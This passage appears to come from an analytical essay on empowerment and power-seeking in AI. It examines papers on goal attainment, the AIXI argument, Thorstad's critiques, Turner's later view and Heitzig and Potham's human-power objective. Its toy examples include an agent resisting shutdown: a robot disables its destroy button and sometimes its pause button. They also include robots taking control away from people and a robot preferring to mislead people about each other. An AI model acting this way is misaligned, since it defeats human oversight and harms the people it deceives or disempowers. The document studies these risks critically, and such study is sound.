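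POWER can account for both problems if we choose a suitable distribution of rewards. Like empowerment, it would overvalue the robot arm's 1,024 points if every state had an independent reward, but it would not if neighbouring points had similar rewards. Empowerment has no reward distribution to choose, so we can only change which differences the sensor reports or how much noise hides them.

### From attained goals to empowerment

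Ruiz-Serra and colleagues start instead with a person's ability to attain particular goals. The person has one of N goals, but an observer doesn't know which, and a robot helps or hinders the person. They consider how likely the person would be to attain each goal if they pursued it, which is the basis of a measure of individual power that Heitzig and Potham proposed in 2026. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the resulting trajectory, which measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens.

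The result is a chain of bounds:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to trajectory ≤ empowerment

In the simplest case, the N goals are equally likely, no trajectory satisfies two of them, and delay doesn't matter. If the person succeeds at least as often as random guessing would, the floor equals the empowerment of an agent with N targets and a symmetric error rate of e, where e is the person's average probability of failure. Otherwise the floor is zero. With four goals and a 90% chance of attaining each, the floor is 1.37 bits.

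An observer can guess that the person's goal was whichever one the trajectory satisfied. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, so Fano's inequality gives a minimum for how much information the trajectory carries about the goal. The goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions, so the trajectory can't reveal more about the goal than the actions convey. Empowerment is at least as large as the information the actions convey, because it is the maximum over all ways of acting, including the person's actual behaviour.

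The floor also links empowerment to POWER. Suppose the outcomes are permanent, the agent reaches one of them in a single step, and the reward is 1 for a randomly chosen outcome and 0 for the rest. POWER is then the average probability of reaching the chosen outcome with the best action, which is the average probability of attaining a goal. High POWER for this kind of goal therefore guarantees a minimum amount of empowerment.

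Empowerment doesn't guarantee attainment in return. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with their board of switches. A robot can make either the board or a set of doors respond to a person, who wants to enter a particular room. With 15 switches, 8 rooms and 4 steps, their formulas give:

| What the robot enables | Empowerment over the trajectory | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
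|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 4 × log₂ 16 = 16 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| The doors | log₂ 33 = 5.04 bits | 3 bits | 1 |

With the doors, the person can enter any of 8 rooms at any of 4 steps, or never enter one, which gives 33 trajectories. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would enable the switches and leave every room shut. The gap grows without limit as we add switches or steps.

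Counting only final states doesn't remove the problem. Four steps can produce 1,941 different switch settings, or 10.9 bits, compared with nine final positions, or 3.17 bits, when the doors work. It also wouldn't help if the person used the switches to signal which room they wanted, because goal revelation can't exceed 3 bits with eight equally likely goals.

Whether POWER favours the switches depends on the reward distribution. If every combination of position and switch setting has an independent uniform reward, the switches give the person 32,768 lasting outcomes and a POWER close to 1 as γ approaches 1. The doors give nine lasting outcomes and a POWER of 0.9. If only the person's position affects the reward, the switches give a POWER of 0.5 and the doors still give 0.9. POWER avoids the error only when its reward distribution reflects what the person might want.

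Goal revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. Suppose there are two goals, each with a 90% chance of success, and failures look the same for both. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the controls and the person keeps using them as before, each goal produces the result intended for the other. An observer learns just as much about the person's goal, but the person never succeeds. The swap doesn't change empowerment or ordinary POWER, because both are calculated as if the person used the controls in the best possible way.

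For goals that overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a floor that we can estimate from records of interactions. Let P be the share of interactions that satisfy the person's goal, and let K be the average number of the N goals that an interaction satisfies, intended or not. Then goal revelation, and therefore empowerment, is at least

P log₂[P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

With eight goals, a 90% success rate and two goals satisfied on average, the estimate is 1.37 bits. Calculating it requires the person's actual goal for each interaction, which may be the hardest part to obtain.

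Their simulations give some idea of how closely the measures agree in ordinary cases. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, eight actions led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and each outcome was a possible goal. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

The floor rises with the average chance of attaining a goal, so in these environments it ranks states in the same order as POWER for single-outcome goals. The floor's rank correlation with empowerment averaged 0.58, so the two measures ordered about 79% of pairs of states the same way. The simulations had no useless switches and no swapped controls, so agreement could be much lower in worlds that contain either.

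### Most goals, and one particular goal

The power-seeking theorems are about most reward functions in an environment. An agent that maximises empowerment has one particular reward function, in which each state's reward is the influence available there. Evidence about most reward functions doesn't automatically apply to this one, or vice versa.

At the fork, an agent that maximises the discounted sum of empowerment always goes to the larger side, while 80% of random goals lead there. The empowerment maximiser goes there to reach the junction, where it has 3.58 bits of empowerment for one step. It doesn't prefer any permanent end state to another, because its empowerment is 0 bits forever in all of them. An agent with an ordinary goal instead goes to the larger side because the end state it wants is there.

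Suppose the agent could also wait at either junction. The empowerment maximiser would go to the larger junction and stay there permanently, because it would have 13 possible outcomes there, or 3.70 bits of empowerment. An average-reward maximiser with a random goal would settle in that junction only one time in 17, because it could stay in any of 17 places. Most goals require an agent to give up options, but an empowerment maximiser has a reason to keep them.

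The corridor shows that maximising empowerment and pursuing most random goals can even require opposite actions. When the agent could see the key and couldn't put it down, a long-horizon empowerment maximiser left it alone, because picking it up cut the number of lasting outcomes from 47 to 32. If each of these outcomes has its own independent uniform reward, picking up the key also lowers POWER, from 47/48 to 32/33 in the limit as γ approaches 1. But 32 of the 47 outcomes require the key, so fetching it is optimal for 68% of random goals.

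The theorems formally cover the empowerment reward function. But they count all the rearrangements of its rewards, and most of those no longer give each state a reward equal to its own empowerment. What most of the rearrangements favour therefore doesn't determine what the original function favours. For the same reason, the 2026 grid experiment, in which an agent fetched a key, is evidence about empowerment as an objective but doesn't test whether most goals would lead an agent to do the same.

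## How to judge the claim that an empowerment-driven AI system would seek resources

The corridor agent fetches the key at some horizons and ignores it at others, so the word "empowerment" doesn't settle whether a system would seek resources. Five questions settle most cases, asked in this order:

1. Is empowerment the training objective, a bonus added to another reward, or only a measure that an observer computes?
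2. Whose empowerment is it?
3. What are the horizon and the observed variables?
4. Does the resource enlarge the reachable set at that horizon?
5. Does training produce an agent that pursues the quantity?

If empowerment is only an observer's measure, the agent has no reason to raise it, and the other questions don't apply. Song and colleagues used empowerment this way when they computed it for language-model agents.

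If empowerment is a bonus added to another reward, whether the agent seeks resources depends on the bonus's weight and on how heavily the agent discounts future reward. Suppose the corridor agent earns 1 unit of reward for every step it spends in cell 8, plus w units for each bit of 23-step empowerment. Fetching the key raises its empowerment from 4 bits to 5, but the agent loses the cell 8 reward for 15 steps. By my calculation, fetching the key earns more than staying if w is above 0.15 at a discount rate of 0.99, or above 1.42 at a discount rate of 0.9.

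The fourth question is whether an agent that already has the resource, such as a data centre, can reach more distinguishable outcomes within the horizon. The data centre may take a year to build, but the effect of that delay is a separate issue that depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

Training rewards an estimate of empowerment, and a contrastive estimate hardly rises once it is near its ceiling, so training would barely reward any further gain. An agent may also learn to pursue something that merely coincided with reward during training. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent trained on empowerment could similarly learn to collect resources that don't increase its empowerment.

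### The argument from universal AI

One case for concern applies even if nobody chooses empowerment as an objective. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideally rational reward maximiser ends up maximising empowerment. Such an agent would seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward it brings.

Their subject is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Self-AIXI is a version that learns, partly by predicting its own actions. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term that compares this self-prediction with the best policy, and then argue as follows:

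1. Variational empowerment equals empowerment minus the gap between the best policy and the agent's self-prediction.
2. As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero.
3. Variational empowerment therefore reaches its maximum.
4. So an ideally rational agent maximises empowerment and seeks out states with many options.

Most of the trouble is in the first step. In the notation used earlier for decoders, variational empowerment is

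max E[log₂ ( q(A | S) / p(A) )], with the maximum over decoders q

Only the decoder varies here, while the probabilities p with which the agent acts stay fixed, so a perfect decoder gives the mutual information for that p. Empowerment is the maximum of this mutual information over p. Hayashi and Takahashi also define it that way, but they then use the maximum in a formula that requires the value for a fixed p. Their "variational empowerment" is the effective empowerment of the best policy, which can be far below the capacity.

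The corridor agent that always walks to cell 15 is an example. Once it predicts its own behaviour perfectly, the gap is zero, but its variational empowerment is still 0 bits. Closing the gap improves its prediction without changing its options, and nothing in the argument gives it a reason to raise its potential empowerment.

Another problem is that, when filling in the formula, they equate the probability of the actions given the result with the product of the policy's probabilities at each step. For a single action, this makes the top and bottom of the fraction identical, so the logarithm is zero and every state has zero empowerment. Over several steps, the expression measures how much the agent's observations affect its later actions, which is roughly what Abel and colleagues call plasticity, rather than how much its actions affect its later observations.

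The second step also needs more than the argument provides. Hayashi and Takahashi cite a result showing that the agent's expected reward approaches the best possible, but two policies can earn the same reward and behave differently. If two actions are equally good, the agent may settle on one while the reference policy uses the other, and the two policies then never converge. The added term is also optional. Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge that setting its weight to zero restores the original Self-AIXI.

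They also connect empowerment with curiosity, arguing that an agent reducing its uncertainty will seek control. But an agent can have empowerment even when it has nothing left to learn. One that knows every detail of the corridor still has 4 bits of empowerment in cell 8.

I think the best defence of Hayashi and Takahashi is that their conclusion doesn't need their derivation. They imagine an agent choosing between a region where it has a lot of control and one where it has little, with the same short-term reward in both. A reward maximiser might be indifferent, but an agent that values empowerment would go where it has more control. This is true of an agent with an empowerment bonus, and the 2026 grid experiment with a key points the same way. But it shows nothing new about AIXI, which maximises long-run reward and so would already care about options that pay off later. Hayashi and Takahashi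 also expect designers to tune or fade out the bonus so that external reward eventually dominates, and any power-seeking that remained would then be instrumental. Their paper therefore supports concern about systems built to value empowerment, but gives little reason to think that all capable systems value it.

### Doubts about power as a means

Most of the philosophical criticism concerns instrumental power-seeking, where an agent wants power as a means to some other goal. Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that power would help to achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The argument for existential catastrophe requires a third claim, that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a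 bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

A defender can answer that people get such scruples from their upbringing, and that we can't assume a trained system would have them. Thorstad responds that language models understand instructions well. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understands what people mean by such a request, but weaker evidence about what a system would do after long training on a reward, since describing the right action and taking it are different abilities.

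How much of this applies to a direct empowerment objective depends on the first of the five questions, whether empowerment is the system's only goal or a bonus. If it is a bonus, other goals can outweigh it, as the reward in cell 8 did. A pure empowerment maximiser has no other goals to restrain it. How far an agent would go in seeking resources remains a separate question, because it can fetch one key, return to cell 8 and stop there.

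Thorstad objects that the counting in the theorems is "motivationally inert". An agent maximises the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would favour something else. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

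The best answer I know of to Thorstad's objection is to count only the goals that training has left open, as Krakovna and Kramar do. That partly answers it, but someone still has to say how likely each remaining goal is, so the objection still applies. It doesn't apply to a direct empowerment objective, because there we know the goal and don't have to count anything.

He also proposes a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of them in one step but can never leave the network. By the logic of the theorems, entering it is the best choice under most goals. Either the agent would enter, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what it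 will do.

A defender can take the second option and count only the differences that might plausibly matter to an agent, given its goals. There are probably many of these in the outside world and few in Dreamland. The conclusion then holds, but only with a substantive assumption about goals, which is roughly what Thorstad wanted to get defenders to concede.

For an agent that maximises empowerment, Dreamland has a different effect. Suppose cell 8 has an entrance to a Dreamland of 64 states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can also stay put there. These are calculations:

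| Horizon | Empowerment in cell 8, without the key | Empowerment inside Dreamland |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 bits | 6.00 bits |
| 2 | 6.11 bits | 6.00 bits |
| 23 | 6.32 bits | 6.00 bits |

With a horizon of one step, the agent enters Dreamland and never leaves. With two steps or more, it is better off outside, where it can still reach all 64 dream states as well as some of the corridor. If each resting place has an independent random reward, two thirds of goals would eventually lead the agent into Dreamland. The far-sighted empowerment maximiser stays out, although we might have expected it to be the agent most attracted to Dreamland.

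Finally, Thorstad objects that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown, whereas the catastrophe argument needs agents that set out to disempower people. The theorems would still matter if they applied, because a system that resists being switched off is a serious problem even if it has no further goals. But he is right that avoiding shutdown is different from taking over, and that predicting a takeover requires a separate argument.

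### When options have no common ranking

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* offers more support for the idea of instrumental power-seeking. It defines an agent as more powerful when the agent can choose from a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). If one choice keeps every lottery that another offers and adds more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to take the choice with the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to do so.

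The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that results like these are close to true by definition, since being able to get what you want is obviously useful. The paper's answer is that the results also show that an agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get the larger set, when that set extends the smaller one in every direction. I think this is a fair answer, although it doesn't specify how large a risk. An empowerment objective does specify this, and the corridor agent would accept a risk of at most 20% to go from 4 bits to 5.

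A more damaging limitation is that many choices have no ranking of this kind. Take four possible outcomes and two kinds of control:

- The agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely.
- The agent can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each.

Whether an agent prefers to rule out one of four outcomes or to make one more likely depends on what it wants. If it finds three outcomes perfect and one terrible, it prefers to rule out the terrible one, which gives it a perfect outcome for certain, instead of five times in six if it made a perfect one more likely. An agent that wants only one of the four prefers to make that outcome more likely, because this gives it a probability of 1/2, while ruling out another outcome gives it only 1/3. We therefore can't say which kind of control an agent would seek without knowing what it wants.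 The paper proves that no complete ranking of situations can avoid this problem.

Empowerment ranks all situations by giving each one a number. By my calculation, ruling out an outcome is worth 0.42 bits and raising one is worth 0.21. Empowerment therefore can't always predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent trained to maximise empowerment would rule out an outcome, so this limit is a problem only for predictions about instrumental power-seeking.

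The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger when the agent has more power to gain. If seizing power would let an agent bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, it would rarely do better by declining, whatever its goal. The results support the prediction much less where many powerful parties hold each other in check and grabbing power is risky.

Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. In the same paper's example, friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking, so each has complete power over the order. Thorstad reports a related point from Gallow, that disempowering people might remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

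These points do carry over to an agent that maximises empowerment directly, but whether it gains by taking control from other people depends on how they act. Suppose a second person shares the corridor agent's lamp and sets it at random after the agent has acted. The lamp then adds 0 bits to the agent's empowerment instead of 1, so the agent has a reason to take the switch away. If the person instead sets the lamp however the agent asks, the lamp adds the full bit and the agent gains nothing by seizing it. An empowerment maximiser therefore has reason to remove other people's control when they act independently of it, which is usually when that control matters most to them.

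### Turner's later view

Turner already doubted part of this picture in 2021, when he said on the podcast AXRP that maximising an objective seemed an unnatural frame for getting the properties we want from advanced AI. He also agreed with the host that maximising power in the real world would mean accumulating generally useful resources, and said you wouldn't want that as a default policy. In one of his test environments, an agent stands beside a conveyor belt that is about to drop sushi off the end. He thought an agent maximising its power would prefer to stop the sushi from falling, and so would one trying to keep its power constant. Neither agent had a reward for saving the sushi, but letting it fall would close off options.

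He later became much more critical of his own theorems. He came to see optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment, and said he had made a serious error by ignoring a critic who told him so at the time. He thinks his later work on retargetable procedures is more likely to apply to realistic agents, because it doesn't assume optimality.

A theorem about optimal policies may still be informative if training gets close to them, as it does in a small grid, but nobody has shown that large systems get close in the relevant sense. Turner's criticism, a version of the fifth question, also applies when empowerment itself is the reward. That reward determines what an optimal agent would do, but the trained agent may do something else.

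### Maximising a person's power instead

One response to the worry about an agent that seeks its own empowerment is to have it maximise a person's empowerment instead. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) reviews some earlier attempts, which used approximations of empowerment such as the variance of the final states under random behaviour. Variance can be a poor substitute for empowerment. A person who can reach only the two ends of the corridor has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 240, while a person who can reach 16 neighbouring cells has 4 bits and a variance of 21.

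Their own measure starts from goals. Let V(g) be the probability that the person attains goal g, given their limited rationality and what they know about the robot's commitments. The person's power in bits is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)², summed over the possible goals

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, while one who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with a different pair of outcomes, has 0 bits. Because the measure also allows for the person's mistakes, the robot shouldn't offer as many options as possible, whereas a robot that maximised empowerment might. In one model, the robot would offer about 19 options to a person with a rationality setting of 3.

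Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small gridworld with one robot and one person, who stood behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which cell the person wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. An agent that wanted the key for itself would start the same way, so an observer who saw only the start couldn't answer the second question. Five runs on one map show that the method can work, but they are little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

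Their boxes-and-switches example shows how such a robot can end up with more power than the person it serves. The robot faces a row of boxes, each full of switches that control separate aspects of the world. The person can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches in each box, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot can open boxes, hand switches to the person and operate those it keeps. The person can operate only the switches they are given.

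Suppose each box holds 10 switches, 4 of them with readable labels. The robot opens the first box and gives the person those 4, which increases the person's power. It keeps the other 6, because handing them over would take time and wouldn't help a person who can't tell what those switches control. Then it opens the next box. After five boxes, the person has 20 switches and the robot has 30. If the person and the robot can each set all their own switches and see the results, the person has 20 bits of empowerment and the robot has 30, and the difference grows by 2 bits with every box.

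In this version, the robot never uses the switches it keeps. Heitzig and Potham then change the rules so that each new box becomes available only after the robot has flipped all the leftover switches from the last one. The robot now flips them to reach the next box. If some switches could destroy the world, the robot's best choice might eventually be to stop opening boxes. But Heitzig and Potham designed it to choose a worse action now and then, as a guard against over-optimisation, so it could still open another box.

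The outcome depends on how we measure the person's power. Channel capacity doesn't depend on whether the person can read a switch's label, so every switch with a visible effect counts for 1 bit. If opening a box and handing over a switch each take one step, a robot maximising the person's empowerment would hand over all 10 switches in a box before opening the next. After five boxes, the person would hold 50 switches and have no idea what 30 of them do. This avoids a build-up of power in the robot, but giving a person switches they don't understand is an obvious hazard.

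A robot with this objective can also have reason to protect itself. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. With the robot's help, the person has the equivalent of 100 options. At each step, the person has a 1% chance of pressing each working button. The robot always disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently end its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, but disables that too if the person would have only about one option without the robot's help. The more useful the robot believes it is, the more it resists being switched off. This is the behaviour that worried Turner and colleagues, but here it arises from a concern for human power.

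### One person among several

The gridworld had only one person, so the robot never had to choose whose power to increase. Suppose instead that there were two people, Ann, who can bring about 32 outcomes, and Ben, who has one switch with two settings. The robot can take Ben's switch and give it to Ann, who can then bring about 64 outcomes.

| What the robot maximises | Before | After | Does it take the switch? |
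|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's empowerment | 5 bits | 6 bits | yes |
| Ann's and Ben's empowerment added together | 6 bits | 6 bits | indifferent |
| Heitzig and Potham's combined score | −0.53 | −1.02 | no |

A robot that serves only Ann takes away Ben's last choice without any hostility towards him, because its objective doesn't include his power. Adding up both people's empowerment in bits doesn't protect him either. Heitzig and Potham's rule, in its simplest form, gives each person a penalty of 1 divided by their effective number of options. Taking someone from two options to one adds 1/2 to the total penalty, and no gain to a single other person who already has at least two options can offset that. Gains to several people can. If two others go from two options to five each, their gains lower the total by 0.6.

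Their rule doesn't always spread power evenly. When a resource gives people power in proportion to the amount they receive, the robot splits it equally. But if power in bits grows with the square of the amount, splitting one unit equally between two people gives them 0.25 bits each and a combined score of −1.68. The robot instead gives the whole unit to one of them, which leaves them with 1 bit and 0 bits and a higher combined score of −1.5.

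The robot may also score better when people are wrong about each other. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people can each cooperate or defect, and each does best by doing the opposite of what they expect from the other. If both have accurate expectations, one is certain to attain their goal and the other has a 1 in 3 chance. If the robot can make each believe that the other will defect, both cooperate and each has a 3 in 4 chance. With probabilities squared as before, the combined score improves from −10 to about −3.6, so the robot prefers the false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for misleading people about one another, and call for independent attempts to break the approach before anyone relies on it.
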